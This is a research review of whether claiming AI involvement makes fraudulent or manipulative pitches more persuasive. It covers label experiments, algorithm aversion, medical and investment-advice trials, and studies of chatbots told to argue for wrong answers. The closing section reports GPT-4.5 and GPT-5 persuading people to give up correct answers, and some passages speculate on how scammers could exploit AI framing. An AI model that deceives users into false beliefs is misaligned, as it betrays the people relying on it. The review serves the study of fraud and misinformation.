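# How invoking AI affects the persuasive power of fraudulent and manipulative claims

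## What does it mean to invoke AI in a claim?

To invoke AI is to tell an audience that an AI made, powers, recommends or confirms something, whether or not that is true. Companies do this in advertisements, campaigners in messages and swindlers in investment pitches. The idea that mentioning AI makes people credulous is better treated as a hypothesis, because many experiments show no such effect and some show the opposite.

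A seller might pitch an investment product by saying, "Our AI picks the trades. You just fund the account." In this pitch, the AI is the mechanism inside the product. The customer sees neither the reasoning nor the individual trades, and the AI is the only reason given to expect a profit.

Small changes in wording give the AI a different role. In "An AI wrote this market report", the AI is an author, and readers can judge the whole report themselves. In "Our AI recommends buying copper today", it is an adviser, and listeners can weigh its recommendation against their own opinion. In "An independent AI has checked our returns", it is a judge that vouches for someone else's claim.

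The roles differ in how much the audience has to take on trust. An argument can be good or bad whoever wrote it, so AI as author requires the least trust. A mechanism or a judge requires much more, because there may be nothing to inspect. A finding about AI as author may therefore not carry over to AI as mechanism, which complicates applying the research to fraud. Authors and advisers are the easiest roles to test cleanly, because an experimenter can hold a text or a number fixed, but fraudsters rely heavily on claims about AI as mechanism. For example, "Our proprietary AI trading system can't lose!" is one of the sample pitches in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud*, an alert that FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, issued jointly with federal and state securities regulators.

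When a claim invokes AI as a judge, people's deference to the AI can help spread false stories or help expose them. Ma, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Recommendations Amplify the Sharing of True and Fake News*, studied news stories labelled as recommended by AI. Alec Dennis, quoted in Ivy College of Business' *Why AI labels might make fake news worse*, said users might treat AI as "a seal of approval". He also wants to use that deference by having an AI tool tell users when a story is false.

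The definition covers both true and false claims about AI. Overstating how much AI a product or company uses, or what that AI can do, is usually called AI washing. Gartner (2017), a technology research firm, used the term in a July press release and modelled it on "greenwashing", the exaggeration of environmental virtue. This was two years before the 2019 definition from the AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University, which some accounts credit as the first. Gartner complained that more than 1,000 vendors described themselves as AI vendors or said their products used AI, and that many applied the label too freely. AI washing ranges from exaggerating the AI in software that works to, at the extreme, selling a trading bot that does not exist, and securities regulators now bring cases over both.

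### Scams that sell AI and scams that use it

An AI-invoking scam claims that AI produces the promised benefit. An AI-made scam uses AI to write, speak or fake its material, usually without saying so. *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, a review by the Ontario Securities Commission (a Canadian regulator), identifies both trends, describing the sale of supposedly AI-enhanced investments and the use of generative AI in "turbocharging" familiar scams.

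Using AI to commit fraud and invoking AI in a fraudulent claim depend on the audience in opposite ways. A fraudster who clones a grandchild's voice and calls the grandparents for money needs them not to think of AI, while someone selling a fraudulent AI trading bot needs buyers to focus on it. The second scam may involve no AI, and a person with a telephone could run it. A scam can easily do both, as when a faked video of a celebrity advertises an AI trading platform.

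Official statistics do not clearly separate scams made with AI from scams that claim to use it. The FBI first counted AI-related fraud in its report on 2025, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The examples are scams made with AI: fake profiles, cloned voices, and forged identity documents. But according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the count covers complaints that "referenced AI". A victim of a bogus trading bot would presumably mention AI too, while a victim of a well-cloned voice might never know AI was involved. The bureau thinks the figure may be too low.

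Readers can bring the same confusion to experiments. The OSC had more than 2,000 Canadians divide a hypothetical $10,000 among six investment opportunities, some of them fraudulent. Participants put 22% more into the "AI-enhanced" scams than into conventional ones. That figure measures how much a scammer gains by polishing fraudulent material with generative AI tools. It doesn't estimate the effect of telling investors about an AI, though it could easily be quoted as proof that mentioning AI attracts them.

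Evidence that AI-written text persuades therefore doesn't show that the word "AI" persuades, and the two effects can even go in opposite directions. Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, asked people to rate advice on a dating problem without telling them where it came from. They rated the quality of ChatGPT's advice higher, at 6.02 on average, than that of advice from other online workers, at 4.98. In a further study, everyone read ChatGPT's advice, but some were told that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from an online worker. Those told it came from ChatGPT rated its quality lower, at 5.41, than those told it came from a worker, at 5.74.

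### How a label experiment works

That last study is a label experiment, the main method for isolating the effect of mentioning AI. Researchers randomly assign people to see the same content attributed to an AI, to a human or to nobody, then compare what they believe or do. Because the content is identical, its quality cannot explain a difference between the groups. Random assignment also prevents existing differences between people who seek out AI advice and people who avoid it from biasing the comparison.

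*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of naming AI as a message's author. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans each read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but one group read that the author was an expert AI model, another that it was a human policy expert, and a third read nothing about authorship. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

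The AI-written messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, but the AI label added almost nothing. The group that saw the AI label ended 0.11 points above the unlabelled group (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points below the group that saw the human label, a difference also within the range of chance. The 0.11-point difference is therefore the estimated effect of invoking AI, while the 9.74 points are the effect of the messages themselves. The interval is wide enough to allow a small effect in either direction, which could matter to someone sending a pitch to millions of people.

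What such an experiment can show depends partly on whether participants believe the label and on what AI is compared with. Most participants believed the label here, 94.6% in the AI group and 89.3% in the human group. Comparing AI with a human expert is a different test from comparing it with no stated source, and either may be relevant to a seller deciding whether to put "AI" on a pitch.

People who see no label also guess at the source. Among participants who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. In a live conversation, nearly everyone can make the same guess. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Attitudes moved 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with a prominent one, but 98–99% of participants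 in every group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Because participants knew this even without a label, the study is strong evidence about labelling chatbots but rather weak evidence about the effect of believing a source is AI.

Finally, a label usually suggests more than AI alone. Gallegos and colleagues used "expert AI model", which also implies expertise. Leffrang and Mueller (2023), in *AI Washing*, criticize researchers for treating "artificial intelligence" and "statistical model" as synonyms, since vendors who relabel simple statistics as AI expect customers to see a difference. In their two experiments, on numerical prediction tasks with money at stake, grander-sounding labels increased the use of advice when the adviser was human, but they found no such increase for algorithms.

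### Weight of advice

When the AI is an adviser and its advice is a number, researchers can measure how far people follow it. Participants make a first estimate, see the advice, and then give a final estimate. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone first estimates 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 140. The weight is (140 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100) = 0.4, meaning the person moved 40% of the way toward the advice. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it fully scores 1.

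*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports a label experiment that used this measure. The 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice, 163 pounds. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the researchers attributed the figure to an algorithm and 0.30 when they attributed it to other people. Algorithm appreciation means following advice more because it is said to come from an algorithm, and algorithm aversion means following it less for that reason.

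A high score doesn't by itself show gullibility. People typically move only 30–35% of the way towards advice, though they would generally be more accurate if they averaged their own estimate with that of one randomly chosen person, a weight of 0.5. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the participants who trusted the algorithm more were right to do so. If the advice had been 230 pounds, moving the same proportion of the way towards it would have produced the same score. Testing for overreliance, which means continuing to follow an AI when it is wrong, requires an experiment that includes wrong advice.

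The formula also works poorly when the first estimate is close or equal to the advice. If the first estimate is 198, the advice 200 and the final answer 203, the weight is 2.5, even though the answer changed by only five units. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. Logg and colleagues followed the common practice of resetting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, which limits the outliers but counts the small overshoot in the first example as following the advice completely.

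When people have more than one adviser, a single ratio is not enough, so researchers estimate a weight for each source. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) did this in a forecasting game with 69 participants. In rounds with recommendations from two AI systems, participants gave their own first judgment about a third of the weight.

### Discernment

Most claims are not numerical, and the useful measure for these is often discernment, the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, calculate it by subtracting the average accuracy rating of false news from that of true news.

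If people rate unlabeled true claims at 60 out of 100 and false claims at 40, their discernment, the difference between the two ratings, is 20. If adding the label "confirmed by AI" raises the ratings to 70 and 50, discernment is still 20, but a fraudster benefits because every false claim has gained ten points. A study that measured only discernment would miss this gain, and one that tested only false claims could not show whether the label raised belief in all claims or made people worse at telling true from false.

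In three US experiments by Ma and colleagues, labelling stories as recommended by AI made people more likely to share both fake and true news. People pass on stories they have hardly considered, so more sharing doesn't necessarily mean more belief, but it poses much the same problem for a labelling policy.

Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people rate true news as more accurate than false news by about 1.1 standard deviations. If anything, people err towards scepticism, since they are somewhat better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. The pool did not include investment pitches, so these findings may not apply to them.

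### What people say and what they do

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so people can distrust a system and still use it because it is quick or there is no alternative. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on it appropriately. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, students complained of AI's invented facts and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less.

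The gap also appears in label experiments. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023) found that Americans who knew an AI had written a piece of advice thought its author less competent, but thought no less of the advice and were no less inclined to follow it. The study recorded only what participants intended to do, not whether they went on to save money or quit smoking. Leffrang and Mueller, who did observe behaviour, found that labels changed what people said about an algorithm without a matching change in how much of its advice they took.

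For fraud, the outcome that matters is whether people hand over money. Survey answers about trust in AI are poor evidence of whether they would pay for the trading bot. Logg and colleagues gave participants a small financial stake by entering accurate guessers in a raffle for a $10 bonus. The OSC's investors chose where to put $10,000, which is closer to the real decision, but the money was hypothetical.

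## When do people follow advice because it comes from an AI?

Two widely cited papers together suggest that people are more willing to follow an algorithm's advice if they haven't seen it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues found that people moved further towards a piece of advice when they believed an algorithm had produced it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people turned down an algorithm that forecast better than they did, but these participants, unlike Logg's, had watched the algorithm make mistakes.

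### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In one, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well that person had done compared with classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model to make the same forecasts, using the records of hundreds of earlier students.

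Most participants began with 15 practice cases and learned the right answer after each. Depending on their group, they saw the results of their own forecasts, the model's, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose either their own forecasts or the model's to determine their bonus on ten more applicants. The choice applied to all ten, and each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

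Betting on the model paid better in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the applicants, and 90–97% more in two studies that asked people to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, including when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. Among those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had seen the model beat the human. They still chose it less often than people who had never seen it forecast, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

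Watching the model make forecasts mainly lowered people's confidence in it. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model's admissions forecasts averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. In all but one study, confidence in the human forecaster barely changed after people watched humans err, even though the human errors were larger. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's.

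Part of the problem may be that people expect too much of the AI at the start. In the largest study, the control group thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. People who had watched it perform lowered their guess to about 15, which was still far too high.

This kind of aversion depends on people seeing the algorithm's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use an algorithm when its mistakes are hidden or its predictions look nearly perfect. A swindler can arrange both with a fake trading account that displays any record they like. Applying the research to fraud is an extrapolation, because the researchers tested honest forecasts with honest feedback. Whether people notice bad advice at all is a separate question. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016)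 found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. A fraudulent trading bot might exploit this preference by letting users adjust a risk setting.

### Advice from an algorithm nobody has watched

Logg's participants had no track record by which to judge the advice. In several of the experiments, including the photograph experiment described earlier, the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as either other people's estimate or an algorithm's.

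The effect also appeared in tasks where a calculation seems less suitable. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of ten pop songs, their average weight of advice was 0.37 for "an algorithm" and 0.21 for other people. Another 286 predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a possible date, and the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the dating task to 119 researchers, most of them recruited through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision making. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the algorithm's advice 0.14 less weight than advice from other people, but participants gave it about 0.11 more.

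Logg and colleagues also reran Dietvorst's airline task with 403 people who had not seen the model make forecasts. When choosing what to base their bonus on, 88% chose the model over another participant's forecast, and 66% chose it over their own. So some apparent distrust of algorithms is faith in one's own judgment. The results also fit Dietvorst's data, in which people who had not seen the model perform either favoured it or were evenly split.

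These experiments are of limited use to a fraudster because the human adviser was usually an ordinary participant, whose guess is much easier to outdo than the advice of a doctor or a broker. Also, when 70 national security professionals received the same advice as 301 lay people, the professionals discounted nearly all of it, whatever its source. With algorithmic advice, their forecasts ended up less accurate than the lay people's. If that carries over to investing, a pitch that invokes AI should work better on novices than on professional forecasters.

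People probably take the word "algorithm" as a hint that advice is good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that information suggesting the advice was good was the only unique predictor of how far people moved towards it. People seem to give the hint more weight when they doubt their own judgment. Input, a technology magazine, described an experiment in which 1,500 people judged whether a human or an algorithm had counted a crowd more accurately. The larger the crowd in the photograph, the more they favoured the algorithm.

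People sometimes keep favoring a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues cite work from the 1990s in which people agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than from a human, and continued to after seeing the system err.

### Which tasks people would give to an AI

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to explain why people prefer AI in some experiments and humans in others. It proposes the Capability–Personalization Framework, under which people should prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and that the task doesn't need attention to the individual.

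To test this, coders rated 93 kinds of decision on both questions, and the researchers compared people's preferences across the groups. They measured preference with Cohen's d, the difference between responses to AI and to humans in standard deviations, with positive values meaning people favoured AI. Where both conditions held, d was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). For the other decisions, it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). If responses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that a random person judging the AI would be more favourable than a random person judging the human about 58% of the time, where 50% means no difference.

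The paper's supplement gives a figure for each combination. These are the results after Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers:

| | People think AI is more capable | People think AI is less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Personal treatment seems unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| Personal treatment seems necessary | −0.43 | −0.36 |

Three of the four combinations lean towards aversion to AI, and they contain about three quarters of the effects in the table. The literature as a whole therefore leans the same way, although a single average would hide the group of tasks where people prefer AI. The 80% prediction interval for that group, which estimates where most new studies would fall, runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new experiment could find slight aversion even on a task of this kind.

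According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. They also favour it for forecasting stock trends, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). Patients often still want a human to look for skin cancer even when the AI is more accurate, because they feel that medical decisions depend on their own circumstances. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people also prefer a human to run an experiment with human volunteers, although the task is impersonal, because they doubt an AI could do it well.

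The two questions seem to explain more than a simple split between analytical and emotional tasks. When Qin and colleagues replaced them with ratings of how analytical or emotional each task was, no combination of ratings reliably predicted a preference for AI. The evidence is still correlational, though. The scores came from coders rather than participants in the original studies, and the tasks may differ in other ways that matter. Logg's matchmaking result is hard to reconcile with the two questions because romance seems highly personal, although participants there were predicting a stranger's taste and not their own.

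### What the framework predicts for fraudulent pitches

Stock picking seems well suited to scams that invoke AI. People readily believe that a computer can process more market data than a broker, and the future price of copper is the same for every investor. The framework therefore predicts that FINRA's sample pitch about a proprietary AI trading system is more persuasive because it names AI.

The prediction reverses for fake cures and offers of emotional support. A swindler selling a cancer remedy should be more persuasive with an invented doctor than with an invented AI, and a romance scammer should be more persuasive if any use of AI stays hidden.

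The seller also has some control over how personal a task looks. MIT Sloan describes a recruiter who sees CV screening as impersonal work that suits an AI, while the applicants see it as very personal. Financial advice can also be presented either way. "Our AI predicts prices" describes an impersonal calculation, but "our AI will plan your retirement" may make customers wonder whether a machine understands their situation. The framework therefore implies that a fraudster would do better with the first claim.

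The evidence for these predictions is limited. The preference for AI was smaller when researchers measured behaviour than when they measured attitudes, and fraud depends on behaviour. The pooled studies compare AI with humans, while the target of a trading-bot scam may be choosing between the bot and leaving the money in the bank. Findings in finance don't uniformly favour AI either. The pooled studies include *Robo-investment aversion* (Niszczota and Kaszás, 2020).

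### Judging advice and acting on it

Much of the disagreement between studies may come from what they ask people to do with the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found no significant preference between AI and human sources when people only rated the quality of advice, but a general preference for human advice when they had to accept or reject a recommendation. For example, people rate an AI's health plan as highly as a human's when they don't have to act on it, but are more likely to adopt the plan when a human recommends it.

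This might explain why the AI label had so little effect in the persuasion experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, whose participants rated their support for policies and did not have to act. It also counts against the idea that naming AI helps a fraudster, because the victim of an investment scam has to act, and people who have to act prefer human advice on average.

The preference for human advice weakens when a decision feels psychologically distant, for example because it has little personal relevance. Distance may also help explain why the founding papers differ. One suggestion, reported in a Boston University note on Logg and colleagues, is that their participants were making judgments about other people, while much of the research on aversion concerns decisions people make for themselves.

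For a trading bot, the two meta-analyses suggest different conclusions. The impersonal task should make customers favour AI, but having their own money at stake should make them favour a human. A fraudster could try to reduce customers' concern about their money by asking for a small first deposit or presenting the account as an experiment, but neither meta-analysis tested this. It is unclear whether the impersonal task or the money would matter more.

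### Medical advice

The clearest evidence that invoking AI can reduce trust comes from medicine. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments. Participants read four patient questions, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, with an answer to each. ChatGPT drafted the answers, and a doctor edited and checked them. All participants read the same text, credited to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with AI.

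In the first experiment, 1,050 people from about 60 countries rated answers labelled as a doctor's more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) than the same answers labelled as an AI's, but no easier to understand. The pattern repeated in the second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, who were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought an AI had been involved (d of at least 0.31). The label alone caused these modest differences.

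In both experiments, advice credited to both a doctor and AI scored below advice credited to a doctor alone. In the first, it did no better than advice credited to AI alone on reliability or empathy. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may see AI as dehumanising or believe that it neglects what is unique about them, which is close to the personalization half of the framework.

The study's one behavioural measure showed no such gap. At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers. Of those who read the doctor's label, 19.3% saved it, against 18.5% for the AI label and 22.9% for the joint one, and neither difference from the doctor's label was significant. People who say they trust an AI doctor less may be just as curious to try it. Saving a link is a much smaller step than following a treatment, but a scam needs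 that kind of step at the beginning. The participants were also imagining themselves in other patients' positions, so the lower willingness to follow the advice reflects only what they said they would do.

Mentioning AI can also hurt the reputation of the person who uses it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor whose description either left out AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Any mention of AI lowered ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy, even when the use was administrative and didn't involve the patient's care. Willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 points with no mention of AI, 3.32 with administrative use and 3.15 with therapeutic use.

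### Pay and the promise of human expertise

Participants had nothing at stake in most of these medical ratings. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when accuracy affects earnings. Almost 1,500 people estimated prices with advice from an algorithm. Some received fixed pay, some earned more for their own performance, and others competed in a tournament. People in both incentive groups spent longer on the task and relied more on the algorithm than those on fixed pay.

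Greiner and colleagues cite studies from 1986 and 1990 with the opposite result, in which financial incentives seemed to push people into unproductive effort of their own when they could have used the algorithm. The newer result is a reason not to assume that real stakes make people sceptical of AI advice. It is compatible with the finding that decision-makers prefer humans, because Greiner's participants had no human adviser to turn to instead, much like a person alone with a trading app.

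Greiner and colleagues also found that people used the algorithm's advice more when it was described as incorporating human expertise, especially if they were on fixed pay. For a seller, "AI trained by veteran traders" may therefore be a stronger pitch than "AI" alone. The same combination didn't help in Reis's medical experiments, so its value seems to depend on the task. Wording may matter too, since Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a human and an AI working together significantly more after being assured that the human would make the decisions.

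### Findings from before and after ChatGPT

Most of this evidence is older than the chatbots people now associate with "AI". Dietvorst's paper first appeared online in 2014, and Logg's experiments were finished by 2018. Qin's meta-analysis came out in 2025, but its newest articles date from 2022, and ChatGPT was released at the end of that year. Greiner and colleagues published in *Management Science* in January 2026 but submitted the paper in 2022, according to its manuscript number.

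When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, the most common type of answer, at 42%, was mathematics, an equation or a calculation. Someone who hears "AI" today may instead think of a fluent chatbot that sometimes invents facts, so the adviser in these experiments may not be the one people imagine now. Later experiments on product names show that the wording of the label can matter in itself.

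The reluctance to trust AI in medicine persists in newer studies, including Reis's experiments, which used text from ChatGPT, and the 2025 study of doctors who use AI. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, an experiment published in June 2026, people rated advice from a licensed nurse as more credible and more worth taking than the same kind of advice from either of two AI sources. However, they relied more on whether a recommendation seemed intuitive than on its source, especially when the risk was high. A false health claim that matches what people already believe may therefore gain more credibility from its familiarity than it loses from an AI label.

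Showing that an AI performs better doesn't always persuade people to use it. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that participants showed little interest in an AI's help with decision tasks, even after learning that language models had scored highly on the tasks and that they themselves had scored lower. They didn't believe that AI would improve their performance or efficiency. That is a problem for any seller whose main argument is that the AI outperforms humans.

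*Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a separate meta-analysis with more than 76,000 participants, found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21) that has shrunk over the years, particularly in people's judgments of how competent AI is. If the Capability–Personalization Framework is right, this trend should make naming AI helpful for more impersonal tasks but leave responses to AI in therapy and diagnosis largely unchanged. The average is a poor guide to any single pitch, because the prediction interval for a new study runs from −1.20, a very strong aversion, to 0.78, a strong preference for AI.

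## Do people notice when an AI adviser is wrong or working against them?

Most of the experiments so far used good advice, but fraud depends on people following bad advice. To study this, researchers have given people unsound investment plans and chatbots instructed to defend the wrong answer.

People might follow bad advice from an AI because of what they assume about it once they think it is an AI, or because of the arguments it gives. Only the first is an effect of invoking AI, and many of these experiments don't separate the two.

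### Bad investment advice from a person and from an AI

A trial by the OSC comes close to testing reputation alone. The regulator and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research and policy consultancy, asked 7,771 Canadian adults to divide a hypothetical $20,000 among shares, fixed income (mainly bonds) and cash. Participants first answered three questions about their age, attitude to risk and when they might need the money, which sorted them into conservative, balanced and growth investors. They then received a suggested allocation from a fictitious firm, WealthTogether. Depending on their group, the adviser was a person named Alex, Alex using an AI tool, or an AI tool named Kai.

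The suggestion was either sound or plainly unsound for that type of investor. For a conservative investor, the sound plan was 20% shares, 75% fixed income and 5% cash, while the final version of the unsound plan was 75% shares, 20% fixed income and 5% cash.

The OSC ran a second wave of its experiment because of a flaw in the first. The unsound plans in the first wave put 20% into cash, far above industry norms, but participants tended to hold about 20% in cash regardless of the advice. As a result, they deviated 14.5% less from the unsound plans than from the sound ones. About three months later, the OSC recruited new participants, set cash at 5% in every plan and added a group that got no advice, which also kept about 20% in cash. The main analysis, of 4,834 people, combines the sound-advice groups from the first wave with the unsound-advice groups from the second.

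The OSC measured how far people deviated from a plan by squaring the gap between the suggested and chosen percentages for each of the three assets and adding the squares. Someone who received the 20/75/5 plan and chose 30/50/20 would score 10² + 25² + 15² = 950. On this measure, people advised by Alex with the AI tool deviated 8.9% less than people advised by Alex alone, which the OSC equates to $404 of the $20,000. People advised by Kai deviated 3.5% less than people advised by Alex alone.

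The preference for the combined adviser had a p-value of 0.037, meaning that if the adviser made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. Researchers often accept anything below 5%, but the OSC made four comparisons, and four independent tests at that level would give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. The OSC therefore set a stricter threshold of 0.0125, which the result did not meet. The first wave showed a similar gap of 11.0%, but that is weak confirmation because both analyses use the same sound-advice groups. The preference may be real, but the evidence from this trial is only suggestive.

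The trial did not detect a difference in how closely people followed unsound advice from the AI and from the human. The OSC found no significant interaction between the type of adviser and the quality of the advice. In its summary, the OSC interprets the similar results for the two advisers as a sign that Canadians trust AI suggestions. That reading is generous, since people could be equally wary of both, and a real difference could be too small for the trial to detect.

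The bad advice did influence people. Conservative investors with no advice put 35% of their money into shares on average, while those with unsound advice put in 45%, or $2,000 more. That is 25% of the way towards the bad target for shares, using the weight-of-advice formula on these averages. Those with sound advice moved 47% of the way towards the good target. Balanced investors responded almost equally to both kinds of advice, moving 29% of the way towards the bad target and 32% towards the good one. These averages pool all three advisers.

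The OSC's comparison, in which people deviated 74% less from sound advice than from unsound advice, overstates how well investors told the two apart. The unsound plans were further from what unadvised people chose, so even someone who ignored the advice would have deviated more from an unsound plan.

Alex was also a stranger to the participants. The OSC expects that real clients would follow a human adviser more closely than its participants did, because they would have a relationship with that person. A fraudster who befriends a victim might therefore gain more from the friendship than from a claim about AI.

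### How fast trust falls

The OSC's participants received one piece of advice and never learned how it turned out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond to an assistant that is repeatedly wrong. In each of four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard enough that students in the first two experiments got only about half right. Participants then chatted with an adviser about five questions, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each chat.

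In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. It argued for the right answer in all four opening chats with one group, and for the wrong answer in all four with another. The first two experiments also had a third group, with which it argued for the right answer half the time. In the fifth chat the adviser always disagreed with the participant, so the researchers could measure how much its record mattered.

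In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every chat. When the always-wrong adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first chat and 35% in the fourth. Each figure is based on only about 18 students, but the drop is large for four short chats. Even so, the adviser persuaded 61% of students in the fifth chat, compared with 95% for the always-right adviser. The fifth question was one each student had felt unsure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

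The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The adviser's influence did not fall. In the fifth chat, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 89% of students and the always-right one persuaded 90%.

A third experiment, with 420 students, randomly assigned who would see the answers. This time, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

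| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

When students were shown the answers, a record of four errors cut the adviser's success to 21%, not significantly above the roughly 3% expected by chance. When the answers were not shown, nearly half the students let an adviser that had always been wrong talk them out of something they knew. The difference between 38% and 48% in that row is within the range of chance, so a good record did not help the adviser either.

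Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and is then lost, with little sign that it builds up. In their fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, participants sided with the model in 83% of their first disagreements with it, before it had a track record. This fits Dietvorst's finding that people begin with inflated expectations of an algorithm and lower them after seeing it err. A scam may therefore only need to avoid losing people's trust in its AI.

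The customer of a fake trading platform is at best like the students who never saw the answers. An invented run of profits might be worse, because it would imitate the condition that persuaded the most people, in which the adviser was always right and students saw the answers. Jones and colleagues gave only truthful feedback, so the effect of false feedback is a guess.

The students had no money at stake, and people who could lose their savings might check more carefully. However, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy.

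### What the arguments add

The hints in the third experiment help to separate the effect of an adviser's arguments from the effect of AI's reputation. A hint consisted of the label "The LLM Assistant says" (LLM stands for large language model) and the supposedly correct answer, with no reasons. The instructions said hints came from "an experimental AI assistant", while students who had conversations were told only that they would talk to "an advisor". Across all the groups, 42% gave up their correct answer after a conversation, which included arguments but no AI label, compared with 17% after a hint, which had the label but no arguments.

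The comparison is imperfect because the students in the conversations probably realised that their adviser was an AI, as 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 in the fourth experiment did. There was also no hint from a human, so we can't tell how much of the 17% came from the AI label and how much from seeing any confident answer.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants following the same instructions. The 263 people making the decisions did not know which kind of adviser they had. They chose the answer their adviser was assigned to argue for 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a human, including chats in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. The difference was larger when the adviser argued for a false answer. In the fifth chat, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of people to accept a false answer, and human advisers persuaded 33%.

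Of the participants who talked to a person, 53% thought it was an AI. Those who made this mistake changed their answers about as often as those who didn't (51% and 47%). This comparison comes close to separating the effect of AI's reputation from the effect of the adviser's words, and being taken for an AI gave no detectable advantage. The evidence is only suggestive because people formed these guesses themselves, partly from how the adviser wrote.

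Language models can also be poor liars, though they seem to be improving. When GPT-4.5 had to defend a false answer, it sometimes admitted the right one. It did so in 4.6% of these chats on the questions also used with GPT-5, while GPT-5 never did so in 702 chats.

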